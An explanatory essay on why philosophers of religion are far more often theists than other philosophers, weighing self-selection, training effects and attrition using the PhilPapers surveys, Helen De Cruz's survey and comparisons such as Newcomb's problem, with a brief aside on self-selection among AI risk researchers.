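# Self-selection and expertise in specialist opinion: philosophers of religion and AI risk researchers

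## The survey result and the two ways to explain it

The philosophy of religion examines religious claims, above all the claim that God exists, and the arguments for and against them. Most of its specialists are theists, meaning they believe or lean toward believing that God exists, while most other professional philosophers are atheists. The evidence comes from the PhilPapers Surveys of 2009 and 2020, two large polls of the profession by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion endorsed theism, against 17% of other philosophers. In 2009, counted slightly differently, the figures were 72.3% and about 11.5%.

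A specialist effect is the difference between how specialists in a question's field answer it and how everyone else in the survey does. This one is 61 percentage points, about twice as large as any in the 2020 survey outside the philosophy of religion.

People on both sides of the dispute about God cite these surveys. An atheist can point to the profession as a whole, where about two thirds of respondents are atheists. A theist can reply that a logician or a philosopher of language may never have studied the arguments about God carefully, and that those who have are mostly theists. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay in the newsletter Reflections on What Matters, makes roughly that reply. Its strength depends on why the specialists differ from their colleagues, which the percentages alone cannot establish.

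### Whom the surveys asked

Bourget and Chalmers (2014) describe the first survey in *What do philosophers believe?* They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, 62 of them in the United States. They picked departments strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking universities. The survey was completed by 931 people (47.2%). One of its 30 questions was "God: theism or atheism?" Respondents could accept either answer, lean toward it, or choose an alternative such as "agnostic/undecided" or "the question is too unclear to answer". The published totals combine "accept" with "lean toward", so a respondent counted as a theist may only lean toward theism. In these totals, 72.8% chose atheism, 14.6% theism and 12.6% something else.

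Respondents named up to six areas of specialization each, and 47 named the philosophy of religion, so the group probably includes some people for whom it is a sideline. The philosopher Edward Feser published the group's breakdown within weeks in *trust experts* (2009), with 72.3% (34 people) for theism, 19.1% (9) for atheism and 8.5% (4) for other answers. Each respondent accounts for about two percentage points. If the 47 were a random draw from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for theism would run from about 58% to 83%. Even the bottom of that range is five times the rate among the other 884 respondents, of whom 102 were theists.

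*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, had 100 questions and a much wider reach than the first survey. The invitation went to 7,685 philosophers: regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed it. On God, 66.9% chose atheism, 18.9% theism and 14.0% something else. The share choosing theism was up from 14.6% in the first survey, but the increase seems to come from the broader group surveyed, since theism fell from 14.6% to 12.5% in departments comparable with those of the first survey.

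With a response rate of 23%, the people who replied may have been unusual. Correcting for gender and area of specialization hardly changed the overall theism figure (from 18.8% to 19.1%, counting those who skipped the question), but there was no record of what the non-respondents believed about God. Still, non-response is unlikely to explain the gap. If philosophers of religion really divided 17 to 83 between theism and atheism, as other philosophers do, the theists among them would have had to reply at about seventeen times the rate of the atheists to produce the published result, with no such imbalance anywhere else in philosophy.

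### Why both 78% and 69.5% circulate

Sources give two figures for the share of theists among philosophers of religion in 2020. Both appear to be right, and they differ because they use different denominators.

The survey's comparison of specialists with everyone else leaves out all the "other" answers and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Bourget and Chalmers explained in their report on the first survey that answers such as "insufficiently familiar with the issue" vary between the two groups for reasons unrelated to what they wanted to measure. Excluding these answers is sensible for most questions, but on this one "other" also includes agnostics, who may know the arguments well and remain undecided. Leaving them out makes each group look more settled than it is.

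The 69.5% figure is a share of all respondents who specialize in philosophy of religion, including those who gave some other answer. Reflections on What Matters reports it, citing the survey's website with the answers filtered by specialization. It is consistent with the published 77.8% (which rounds to 78%) if that percentage excludes other answers and a little under 11% of these respondents gave one, since 69.5 divided by 89.3 is 0.778. That share is plausible, given that it was 8.5% in 2009.

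The same care is necessary in comparing the two surveys. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013), a post on a network of sceptics' blogs, quoted the 2009 result with "other" answers removed: 20.87% of specialists were atheists, against 86.78% of the rest. Theists therefore made up about 79% and 13%. Set out by method of counting, the share of theists in each group looks like this:

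| Survey | Answers in the denominator | Philosophers of religion | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | All | 72.3% | 11.5% |
| 2009 | Theism and atheism only | 79% | 13% |
| 2020 | All | 69.5% | about 15% |
| 2020 | Theism and atheism only | 78% | 17% |

The 15% is calculated from the overall total and the specialists' share of it. When the same method is used for both years, the proportion of theists among specialists fell by one or three points between 2009 and 2020, depending on the method. The 2009 survey included only 47 specialists, too few for either change to mean much. The 72.3% for 2009 and the 78% for 2020 come from different methods, so comparing them wrongly suggests that the field has grown more theistic. The gap between specialists and other philosophers appears with every method.

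Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* makes another common mistake by attributing the 72.8% figure for atheism to "3226 philosophers". The 3226 people who took the 2009 survey included students and members of the public, and the 72.8% figure covers only the 931 faculty members.

### Expert knowledge or self-selection

Adriano Mannino, writing on the group blog Crucial Considerations, gave the two explanations the names they often go by. Skeptic Ink reproduces much of his post. The "Expert Knowledge" explanation is that philosophers of religion know the arguments for and against God's existence better than anyone, and that those arguments together make God's existence more probable than not. The "Selection Bias" explanation is that people often become philosophers of religion because they are already religious, or at least think it quite likely that God exists.

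Both explanations appeared around the same time as the data. In December 2009 What's Wrong with the World (2009), another group blog, predicted that atheists would blame the result on believers who had "flooded into" the field with non-philosophical reasons for their faith. It favored the explanation that the people who had studied the arguments in depth understood them best. By 2012 philosophers were debating whether non-experts should defer to the theist majority, and whether dissenting experts should lower their confidence. The blogger exapologist (2012), in *Quick Links*, summed up the main reply as an appeal to self-selection together with motivated reasoning and confirmation bias. Self-selection concerns who enters the field, while the other two are faults in how a person weighs arguments. They would help to explain why a group that started out convinced stays convinced after years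 of reading the other side.

Mannino's "Expert Knowledge" conflates the claim that working in the field moves people toward theism with the claim that it does so because the arguments for theism are good. The first could be true without the second, since a doctoral student whose supervisor, examiners and friends are all believers might drift toward belief without being persuaded by any argument. Here, "training effect" means a change of view caused by studying a field's arguments and evidence, or by living among its members, whether or not the change brings people closer to the truth.

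Self-selection means that people enter or avoid a field because of a view they already hold about its central question. Avoidance may matter as much as entry, since an atheist who considers God's existence a settled question has little reason to spend a career on it. Self-selection does not show that the view is wrong. A person can enter the field with an excellent reason for believing in God, in which case the belief is well founded even though specializing did not produce it.

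Mannino's two explanations don't include attrition, in which people leave a field because they no longer hold its prevailing view, so those who remain agree more. Attrition is easy to overlook because the people who would reveal it are no longer in the field.

Allotments, the small plots that townspeople rent to grow vegetables, can illustrate how self-selection, training effects and attrition differ. Suppose nine in ten plot-holders think home-grown tomatoes taste better than shop tomatoes, but only four in ten of their neighbours agree. Perhaps the people who rented plots already thought so, which would be self-selection. Perhaps they had no opinion when they started, and were persuaded either by eating their own tomatoes or by hearing other plot-holders praise home-grown ones every weekend. Both would be training effects, but only the first has much to do with how the tomatoes taste. Or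 perhaps many plot-holders noticed no difference and gave up their plots, which would be attrition. A survey of current plot-holders would find the same nine in ten in each case.

The 2009 counts, excluding "other" responses, give a rough idea of how strong each mechanism would have to be to produce the whole gap alone. Among philosophers outside the field, there were 102 theists and 669 atheists.

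- If a training effect did everything, the 43 specialists would have started out divided like their colleagues, with about 6 theists and 37 atheists. To arrive at 34 theists, about three quarters of those atheists would have had to convert.
- If attrition did everything, the 34 theists would be what remains of an intake that also included some 220 atheists, all but 9 of whom left.
- If self-selection did everything, a quarter of all theist philosophers in the survey (34 of 136) went into the philosophy of religion, and just over 1% of the atheists did (9 of 678).

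These are extreme cases, and a mixture of the two would require less of each. Conversion on that scale, or an exodus of atheists, would be hard to miss in the life stories of philosophers of religion. Individual conversions do occur. Reflections on What Matters names Feser and Antony Flew as philosophers who became theists through studying the arguments. Mannino concluded in favor of self-selection after looking at a survey in which the philosopher Helen De Cruz asked people in the field about their motives and how their beliefs had changed.

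The PhilPapers data cannot show which explanation is right, as the two survey authors acknowledge. In their report on the 2020 results, they allow that prior views may influence specialization in some cases, that specialization may influence views in others, and that the two may interact. They see perhaps a case for giving specialists' opinions extra weight where specialization influences views. But they write that their data "do not speak directly to the direction of influence", and the data also don't show whether specialist opinion tracks the truth. Respondents reported their present views and specializations, but not what they had believed before they specialized. Some philosophers answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, and theism in that group barely changed (10.1% in 2009, 10.7% in 2020). However, they were already faculty members in 2009, so whatever led them into their fields had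 happened earlier.

Self-selection may also have shaped the comparison group. Reflections on What Matters suggests that undergraduates often find philosophy hostile to religion, so believers avoid it or drop out, and the profession ends up more atheist than its arguments warrant. The essay gives no figures, and this effect would have to be separated from the general secular drift of universities. But the logical point is fair. If theists avoid philosophy as a whole, the 17% figure for philosophers outside the philosophy of religion is not a neutral measure of where philosophical reflection leads. An atheist who dismisses the specialists because of self-selection then has to explain why the same objection does not apply to other philosophers.

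The same problem arises for AI risk specialists, whose main work is to study or reduce existential risk from AI. This is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who think the risk is negligible have little reason to take such a job, and those who come to think so after a few years have a reason to leave. But those who stay have probably spent more time on the arguments than almost anyone else. If they rate the risk higher than other people do, an outsider has to work out how much of that difference predates their work in the field.

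## Where specialists differ from other philosophers

Specialists in other areas of philosophy also disagree with their colleagues. For the 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers matched each of the 100 questions with at least one area of specialization and compared specialists' answers with those of other philosophers. They published a list of the 88 answers for which the difference was statistically significant. Six come from the philosophy of religion. Among the other 82, the median difference is about 11 percentage points and the largest is just under 30, compared with 61 on theism.

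Even 11 points probably overstates the usual gap, because the list leaves out differences too small to pass the test. Some of the listed differences will also be flukes. When two groups don't differ, one comparison in twenty still passes by luck, so 100 questions would produce about five spurious differences. Many of the questions had several answers to compare, which would add more. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, were four points more likely than others to say that some knowledge does not depend on experience. Unlike the gap on theism, that difference could be a fluke.

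The only other gap of that size concerns fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the constants of physics fall in the narrow range that permits life. About 74% of philosophers of religion chose design as the explanation, compared with 13% of other philosophers. This adds little independent evidence, because answers about design and about God were strongly correlated (0.72, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship).

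Theists are much rarer in most other fields than in philosophy of religion. Metaphysics is one of those fields, though it studies causation, necessity and explanation, on which several arguments for God rely. In the departments comparable with those of 2009, 16% of metaphysicians were theists, compared with 13% of all philosophers. If skill with these concepts were enough to lead people to theism, one would expect a larger difference. But a metaphysician can know a great deal about causation without having studied an argument for God closely, so the small difference is only weak evidence against a training effect.

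### Five disagreements in other fields

The table gives five of the larger gaps elsewhere in philosophy. Like the 78% figure for theism, these percentages leave out "other" answers.

| Specialists in | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics | Heavyweight realism in metaontology | 69.2% | 39.7% | +29.5 |
| Decision theory | One-boxing in Newcomb's problem | 22.7% | 46.1% | −23.4 |
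| Aesthetics | Aesthetic value is objective | 75.0% | 52.6% | +22.4 |
| Logic | Classical logic | 54.3% | 73.2% | −18.9 |
| Epistemology | One-third in Sleeping Beauty | 69.4% | 54.3% | +15.1 |

Respondents had to know these debates already. The full wording of the logic question, in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, is "Logic: classical or non-classical?"

Metaontology asks what is at stake when philosophers argue about whether, say, numbers exist. Heavyweight realists think such questions have substantive answers that don't depend on how people choose to talk. Self-selection is the more natural explanation for why metaphysicians hold this view more often than other philosophers do, since someone who suspects that disputes about existence are mostly verbal has little reason to become a metaphysician. Working among people who take such disputes seriously may also have some effect.

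The question in aesthetics is whether a painting can be good or bad independently of anyone's taste. Most people hear that beauty is in the eye of the beholder long before they can study aesthetics, and those who reject the saying may be more drawn to the field. But aestheticians also spend years giving reasons for judgments about art, which could persuade them that such judgments can be right. Self-selection seems a slightly more natural explanation.

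The survey doesn't support the generalization that people enter a field when they believe in its subject matter. Meta-ethicists study whether there are moral facts, but the published list contains no significant difference between them and other philosophers on moral realism, the view that there are such facts. Philosophers of science were less likely than other philosophers to accept scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world as it really is (76.5% against 84.3%).

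Introductory courses teach classical logic, the standard system in which every statement is either true or false. Most philosophers learn it as students and have little occasion to question it. Logicians also study rival systems and the paradoxes that motivate them, so their training is the natural explanation for their greater doubt. Some self-selection is also likely, because students who suspect that classical logic is wrong have a research topic, and so more reason to specialize in logic than students who are content to use it in another field.

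In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads? One argument for one-half is that the coin is fair and she has learned nothing she didn't expect. The argument for one-third is that, over many repetitions, a third of her wakings would follow heads. Hardly anyone cares which answer is right before meeting the problem in a class or a paper, so training is again the natural explanation. More than half of the 429 philosophers who gave some response chose neither answer.

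### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the most useful comparison with belief in God, because a large majority of specialists agree on it and the question is far removed from ordinary life. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected them to take both. After the prediction has been made, the person can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

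Two-boxers argue that the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. One-boxers compare what people who make each choice can expect to win. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, one-boxing yields on average *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing yields $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. One-boxing therefore yields more on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005. Two-boxers accept the arithmetic but deny that it is the right calculation to act on, because it treats the choice as evidence about what is in the box and ignores that the choice cannot affect it.

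Many philosophers barely know this problem, and it is hard to choose a career because of a view on something you have never heard of. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 714 of the 1,785 respondents (40%) skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it, compared with about 15 respondents for the question about God. Many people hold a view about God from childhood, so it can influence their choice of specialty long before graduate school.

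*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, compares different groups' answers to Newcomb's problem in the 2009 survey. Among respondents who picked a side, 53% of undergraduates (40 of 75), 40% of faculty (198 of 490) and 30% of decision theorists (8 of 27) chose one box. The share with no settled answer was also lower among decision theorists (13%) than among undergraduates (65%).

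A training effect would produce this pattern, but the three groups contain different people, and the post notes that faculty have been through further selection as well as further study. Students who find causal reasoning congenial may be both more inclined to take both boxes and more likely to finish a doctorate in decision theory. One-boxers might also tire of a literature that is mostly against them and move to another topic. Training is still the more likely explanation, because it doesn't require people to have had strong feelings about the problem beforehand.

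A training effect need not favor the truth. LessWrong members, for example, have given Newcomb's problem far more attention than most philosophers have, and in their 2012 survey 726 chose one box and 78 chose two, which is 90% for one-boxing among those who picked a side. The post suggests that the forum's own articles may be partly responsible, since nearly all of them argued for one-boxing or assumed it. One commenter thought that the members were a self-selecting group to whom the answer already seemed obvious. Either way, two communities that have studied the problem at length strongly favor opposite answers, so prolonged study must have failed to lead at least one of them to the right answer.

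The size of the decision theorists' majority is also uncertain. In the 2020 survey, 48 of them answered the question, of whom about 44 picked a side and 10 chose one box. The 95% confidence interval for one-boxing is about 13% to 37%. Even the top of that range is below the 46% for other philosophers, so the difference is probably real, but it could be under 10 points or over 30.

### Grading specialists by their answers

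Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong contributor, was already a convinced one-boxer when he read the 2020 results. He called decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and went through the other fields to see which did better. He acknowledged that he was judging them by his own views and warned that many of the groups were small.

Bensinger ranked the fields by how far they favored two boxes over one, using the departments comparable with those surveyed in 2009. Decision theorists favored two boxes most strongly, by 73% to 23%. Only two fields preferred one box, aesthetics and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy. Of the 14 aestheticians, 4 chose one box and 3 chose two, so the preference would have reversed if one person had switched from one box to two. With 27 groups in the ranking, a few were bound to stand out by chance. Bensinger suggested, with low confidence, that specialists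 in fields like aesthetics have absorbed less of the culture of analytic philosophy and answer more like ordinary people.

He judged each choice by how much it gets out of the problem, and the two sides disagree roughly about that standard. When taunted that one-boxers end up rich, two-boxers usually reply that the problem is unfair, because the predictor rewards a disposition to choose badly and one could invent a predictor that punished any theory of rational choice. A commenter on the LessWrong post answers that Newcomb's problem is fair because the payoff depends only on what people decide, whatever reasoning led them there. Decision theorists are familiar with this dispute. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an academic collection, discusses an essay by the philosopher Preston Greene that proposes judging decision theories by how well they succeed in securing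 what is of ultimate value. When Greene applies this test to people's dispositions to choose, it favors one-boxing, even if both boxes are transparent and the person can see the extra $1,000 they are leaving behind.

Bensinger may still be right about the boxes, but he runs into difficulty when he uses answers he is already sure of to decide which specialists are competent. He described the question about God as "philosophy in easy mode" and treated a field's rate of theism as a rough measure of its health. He also marked fields down for the view that there is an objective present moment. Decision theorists did well on time, and he liked their answers on personal identity and on whether a person could survive as a digital copy. He was also struck by how much they seemed to like the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, though this was based on five people out of eight. He came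 away much more hopeful about talking to them.

A theist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem could apply the same method and reach the opposite result, ranking philosophers of religion near the top and counting the decision theorists' two-boxing in their favor. Each reader would end up trusting experts who mostly agree with them, and the survey would change nobody's mind. When Bensinger defended his view of time in a later discussion, another participant made a similar complaint, saying that philosophers could dismiss his physics-based argument as quickly as he dismissed their replies, and that they had at least read the argument. Bensinger answered that his confidence was testable, because someone could find the best opposing arguments and see whether they changed his mind or the minds of people both sides respected.

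His approach has some merit. A person with a strong independent reason to think a claim false should think less of a group that accepts it, and how much less depends on the strength of the reason. But the reason should be counted only once. If Bensinger trusts decision theorists less because they favor two-boxing, he can't then cite their poor judgment as further evidence against two-boxing. People who credit specialists selectively have the same problem. Anyone who cites the theist majority in the philosophy of religion simply as expert opinion should, by the same rule, be inclined to take both boxes.

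### Opinions on matters outside the field

If self-selection brings a particular kind of person into the philosophy of religion, specialists should also differ from their colleagues on matters that the field does not study. To some extent they do. In the 2020 survey, specializing in the philosophy of religion had a correlation of −0.42 with judging first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances, 0.18 with accepting capital punishment, and 0.20 with preferring capitalism to socialism. The last two are weak, since a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because Bourget and Chalmers listed only correlations that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

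Arguments about God's existence have little to do with the death penalty, so studying them is unlikely to have directly changed anyone's mind about it. These specialists probably already differed from other philosophers when they entered the field.

The objection is that all three opinions may follow from theism, however a person came to believe in God. Suppose an atheist graduate student finds an argument for God convincing, joins a church and comes to believe that abortion is wrong. She would add to the correlation just as much as a colleague who grew up with both beliefs. The link between theism and views on abortion is strong enough to matter, with a correlation of −0.65 across the whole survey.

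Theism seems to explain a good part of specialists' difference from other philosophers on abortion, but not all of it, based on a rough check of the published correlations. Specializing in the philosophy of religion correlated at 0.40 with theism, and theism correlated at −0.65 with the abortion answer. If specialists differed on abortion only because more of them are theists, the correlation between the specialty and the abortion answer should be about 0.40 × −0.65, or −0.26. It was −0.42. Adjusting for theism with the usual partial correlation formula leaves about −0.23.

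Theism's role is less clear for capital punishment and capitalism. Bourget and Chalmers list the strongest correlations between answers, down to about 0.35, and neither opinion is paired with theism there. If both correlations with theism are below that level, theism could contribute at most about 0.14 to each of the observed correlations of 0.18 and 0.20. It might therefore explain most of them, but it would explain much less if its correlations with these opinions are well under 0.35.

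These calculations are limited because different subsets of respondents answered the questions, and the survey did not record anyone's religion or how devout they were. Theists in philosophy of religion may be firmer or more traditional believers than theists in other fields, in which case adjusting for theism alone would not be enough. Nationality and gender could also explain some of the difference. American philosophers were more likely than others to be theists and to accept capital punishment, while women were less likely than men to accept capital punishment or prefer capitalism. A field with a higher proportion of Americans or men than the rest of philosophy would lean the same way on these questions even if its subject had no influence.

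A better analysis would use the individual responses to compare theists who specialize in the philosophy of religion with theists who don't, matching them for nationality, gender, age and strength of belief. If the two groups gave the same answers on abortion, capital punishment and capitalism, the correlations would add nothing to the theism figures. If their answers differed, self-selection would become more likely but not certain, because devout colleagues can influence a person's politics as well as their theology. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know what each person thought about these questions, and about God, before entering the field.

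## Whether belief came before specialization

In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018), Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and how their beliefs had changed over time. Their answers rely on memory, but they are better evidence of what specialists believed before they specialized than the PhilPapers data.

De Cruz advertised the survey on Philos-L, a mailing list for philosophers, and on two blogs, Prosblogion and Feminist Philosophers. Anyone working in the field at a university could take part, from graduate students upward. Of the 150 people who did, 139 answered enough questions to be included. They could answer the nine open questions at any length. Two graduate students at Oxford, one in philosophy and one in theology, sorted the answers to five of the questions into categories she had devised. The two students agreed fairly well.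 Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.74 and 0.82 on the questions that matter here.

The sample included 85 theists (61.1%), 80 of them Christians, as well as 25 atheists and 8 agnostics. The other 21 people held other views, such as polytheism, or didn't say clearly what they believed. The share of theists is lower than among the specialists in either PhilPapers survey (about 70%, counting all answers). The sample was not random, since it consisted of people who read philosophy blogs and volunteered to write about their religious history. Those with a dramatic conversion to describe may have been keener to take part, which would inflate the number of changes in both directions.

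### Why they entered the field

Respondents could give more than one reason. The most common was religious identity or experience, which 50 people (36%) mentioned. Philosophical interest was second (46 people, 33.1%), followed by education, such as an inspiring professor or a theology degree (28 people, 20.1%), and the cultural or historical importance of religion (20 people, 14.4%). Fifteen people mentioned a religious upbringing. In all, 61 people (43.9%) mentioned religious upbringing, religious identity or experience, or both.

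Only ten respondents (7.2%), all of them Christians, said they entered the field to defend or spread their faith, though others may have had that purpose without admitting it. Critics often call the philosophy of religion apologetics, meaning the defense of a faith the writer already holds, and some of De Cruz's respondents called it that too. More respondents said they wanted to understand something they already believed. One Catholic wrote that philosophy deepened his faith by calling it into question.

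The 43.9% only roughly indicates how many people were believers when they entered the field. It could be too high, because a religious past can attract people who have stopped believing. One professor, a committed Christian as a child, lost the last of her faith during an introductory philosophy course and thought she had been trying ever since to understand what had happened to her. The figure could also be too low, because the coders counted wanting to know whether God exists as a philosophical interest, even though many people who want to know this are religious. De Cruz also expects philosophers to play down influences such as upbringing, since they like to think they follow arguments.

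Her question about motives also went only to people who had entered the field, so the answers cannot show how many atheists avoided it.

### How many changed sides

Respondents also reported whether their religious beliefs had changed, especially since they became philosophers. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to nonbelief and 13 had gone the other way, a net loss of four believers out of 139 people.

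De Cruz also grouped people by their current beliefs. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 were once believers (36%, although her paper prints 33%). Of the 85 current theists, 11 (13%) were once atheists or agnostics. The other seven people who changed sides presumably hold views outside these categories. The difference between the two percentages is statistically significant, but it does not by itself show that studying the arguments makes people less religious.

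Her explanation is instead that the field attracts people who find religion important, and that such people are more likely to have had a religious background, so many of its atheists will be former believers. Regrouping her counts by what people first believed gives a way to test this explanation. The calculation below, which is not in her paper, assumes that anyone she did not count as having changed sides started on their current side.

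| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began as a believer | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Began as an atheist or agnostic | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

About 86 of these 118 people began as believers (73%), and 85 ended as theists (72%). The net change is almost nil.

There were so many believers at the start that even if only a small proportion lost their faith, they would make up a large part of the nonbelievers. If one in five people on each side had switched, about 17 believers would have lost their faith and about 6 nonbelievers would have become believers. Former believers would make up 40% of the nonbelievers, while former nonbelievers would make up less than 9% of the theists. These proportions are close to what De Cruz found, and they would have come about without study favoring either side.

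The nonbelievers were more likely to switch. Of the 86 believers, 12 (14%) left belief, while 11 of the 32 nonbelievers (34%) left nonbelief. The samples are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 8% to 23% and 20% to 52%, so the true difference could be slight or very large. But its direction runs against the claim that study makes people less religious.

Nonbelievers convert at more than twice the rate at which believers lapse, which a theist might take as a sign that the arguments favor God. But the converts did not produce the theist majority. If none of the 11 had converted, 74 of the 118 (63%) would still have been theists.

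If the field had recruited people who were 17% theist, like philosophers outside it, and they had then switched at these rates (14% of believers and 34% of nonbelievers), it would have ended up about 43% theist. That would be a large training effect, but theists would still be a minority. The estimate is also likely too high, because an atheist who chooses to study religion for a living is probably more open to it than one who doesn't.

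Most of the theist majority among philosophers of religion therefore seems to predate their specialization. One measure of self-selection is the entry ratio, which is how many times more likely people who hold a view are to enter a field than people who reject it. If believers outnumbered nonbelievers 86 to 32 among entrants, and 17% of other philosophers are believers, the entry ratio for theism is about 13. That is probably too high, because the 17% describes established academics, some of whom will have lost their faith as students. If 40% of the students who might have entered the field were believers, the ratio would be about 4. Nobody seems to have measured the actual percentage.

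### When the changes happened

De Cruz notes that the people who lost their belief often did so as undergraduates, when they first met philosophical objections to theism. One man traced his atheism to reading David Hume's *Dialogues* in his second year at university. The arguments may well have caused changes like his, but those changes happened before the person had specialized.

Timing matters even more for the converts. A student who comes to believe in God at 19 has a new reason to take up the philosophy of religion. The table would count that student as a nonbeliever who became a theist, even though the belief came before the specialization. Someone who loses interest in God at that age has a reason to study something else, and would then be missing from the table. Both effects make the field seem to turn more people into theists than it does.

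Some of the accounts do describe a training effect. One assistant professor was an atheist when he began studying the philosophy of religion. He worked through many arguments on both sides, decided his first impression of them had been too simple, and came to lean toward belief. He said he knew about the danger of polarization and kept rechecking the arguments.

More people described a change in how they held their view than a change of side. The coders recorded that beliefs had become better grounded or more sophisticated in 23 cases and less dogmatic in 22. Another 25 people reported little or no change. The largest group, 33 people, had histories too complicated for any of the categories or for the table above. One professor had moved between agnosticism and atheism, converted briefly to a broad theism about ten years in, and later settled on a form of atheism.

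De Cruz takes the small share of respondents who reported no change (18%) as a sign that prejudice is less of a problem in the field than critics think. This seems a little generous. After years of study, an open-minded person might report finding better grounds for what they already believed, but so might someone who had read every argument with the conclusion in mind. When she asked respondents how their beliefs related to their work, 20 put religion ahead of philosophy and only 9 put philosophy first. One of the 20 wrote that if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of Scripture, he would "redo my sums", so it seems unlikely that an argument could have turned him into an atheist.

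All of this evidence depends on memory. Someone who has been a confident theist for thirty years may forget how unsure they were at 20, and a convert may exaggerate how firmly they once disbelieved. The philosophers who answered both PhilPapers surveys provide a check that doesn't rely on memory. As mentioned earlier, theism barely changed in that group, and atheism fell only from 78.6% to 77.2%. The same people changed more on the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The share who would divert it fell from 74.8% to 67.4%.

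Conversions in opposite directions could still have nearly or fully canceled out in the totals on God, as they nearly do in De Cruz's sample. The published comparison also doesn't separate the results by specialty. Philosophers of religion made up about 5% of the respondents in 2009. If they made up the same share of this group, a fifth of them could have gone from atheism to theism and raised the overall figure by only one percentage point.

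### Leaving the field

None of these figures include people who left the field. The best known is Keith Parsons, an atheist at the University of Houston–Clear Lake, who announced in September 2010 that he would stop teaching and writing about the philosophy of religion. He had published about twenty pieces in the field and had twice debated William Lane Craig, a prominent Christian philosopher.

Brian Leiter (2010) reprinted much of the announcement in a blog post, *Philosopher of Religion Keith Parsons Calls It Quits*. Parsons had been teaching from a book that argued for God's existence and found its arguments so bad that he dreaded going over them in class. He had come to regard "the case for theism" as a fraud, though he thought the people making it were honest. He felt he could not present it to students as a respectable position, so he handed his courses to a colleague and went back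 to the history and philosophy of science.

Parsons's case differs slightly from attrition as defined earlier, because he had not lost the field's prevailing view. He had argued against it for years, then stopped thinking it was worth arguing about. Either way, a count of specialists includes one fewer atheist.

Parsons (2016), in *John Loftus Interviews Me!*, reported that he was teaching the subject again. Time away and two books, by John Hick and Yujin Nagasawa, had revived his interest. He was still an atheist and still thought the arguments for God failed, but he regretted using the word "fraud" and thought he had judged the best arguments too harshly. He had no plans to publish in the field again. A survey might have counted him as a specialist in some years and not in others.

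Leiter remarked in Religion Dispatches' *A Philosopher of Religion Calls it Quits* that philosophers don't often renounce a field. Public renunciations may be rare, but most people who lose interest in a subject just start writing about another one, and nobody notices. In the same article, John Fischer, an atheist philosopher of religion in California, said he enjoyed exploring creative and subtle arguments even when he rejected their religious starting points. Parsons, whose doctorate was in the history and philosophy of science, complained that philosophy had so little evidence to constrain it, whereas paleontologists at least had bones to measure. Enjoying the arguments gives an atheist a reason to stay in the field that someone who wants an answer lacks.

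A teacher at a Roman Catholic school, commenting on Leiter's post, largely shared Parsons's reaction but planned to carry on, partly because students with doubts learned in class that others had doubts too.

Leiter suspected that Parsons's low opinion of the field was fairly common, mainly among philosophers who had spent less time on it. If Leiter was right, that opinion probably keeps more atheists from entering the field than it drives out later.

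Still, a moderate amount of unseen attrition would change the before-and-after figures. Suppose that for each of the 12 former believers still in the field, another lost their faith and left. Then 98 of 130 entrants (75%) would have begun as believers, and only 85 (65%) would be theists now. Study would have made the entrants less religious overall, but a survey of those who remained would not have shown this. Self-selection would still explain the theist majority, because three quarters of the entrants would already have believed in God.

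### Jobs and money

Employers and funders also influence who stays in the field, though not all in the same direction. Klaas Kraay's *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion* (2013) described a field in which jobs were very hard to find and advisers routinely told graduate students to play down, hide or give up their interest in religion. Many secular universities were hostile to religious belief and even to research on it, while some religious colleges were friendly to both. Many of the most prestigious general journals rarely published work in the field.

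To the charge that philosophers of religion are biased in favor of religion, Kraay replied that a believer at a secular university may also face strong pressure in the other direction. This is a reasonable claim about what people in the field come to think. But hostility to religion also affects who joins the field, and could make it more theistic that way. A student with a passing interest in arguments about God will probably take the advice to write about something else, while one whose faith is at stake has more reason to ignore it.

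It is just as unclear from the funding whether belief or specialization came first. The John Templeton Foundation supports much research in the philosophy of religion, and some philosophers and scientists think its grants give the field credibility it hasn't earned. Kraay disclosed that he held a Templeton grant for a project on whether it would be good if God existed. An atheist can answer that question either way, so such a grant need not attract mainly theists. Kraay gives no figures on what grant-holders believe.

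An anonymous graduate student, commenting on Leiter's post, blamed the field's growth on this kind of funding and on religious institutions that employ theist philosophers. Leiter said the field had grown for two decades. The growth may not have lasted, since philosophy of religion had one of the largest relative declines of any specialty between 2009 and 2020 in the leading departments that PhilPapers compared. Part of that decline could come from differences in who replied to the surveys.

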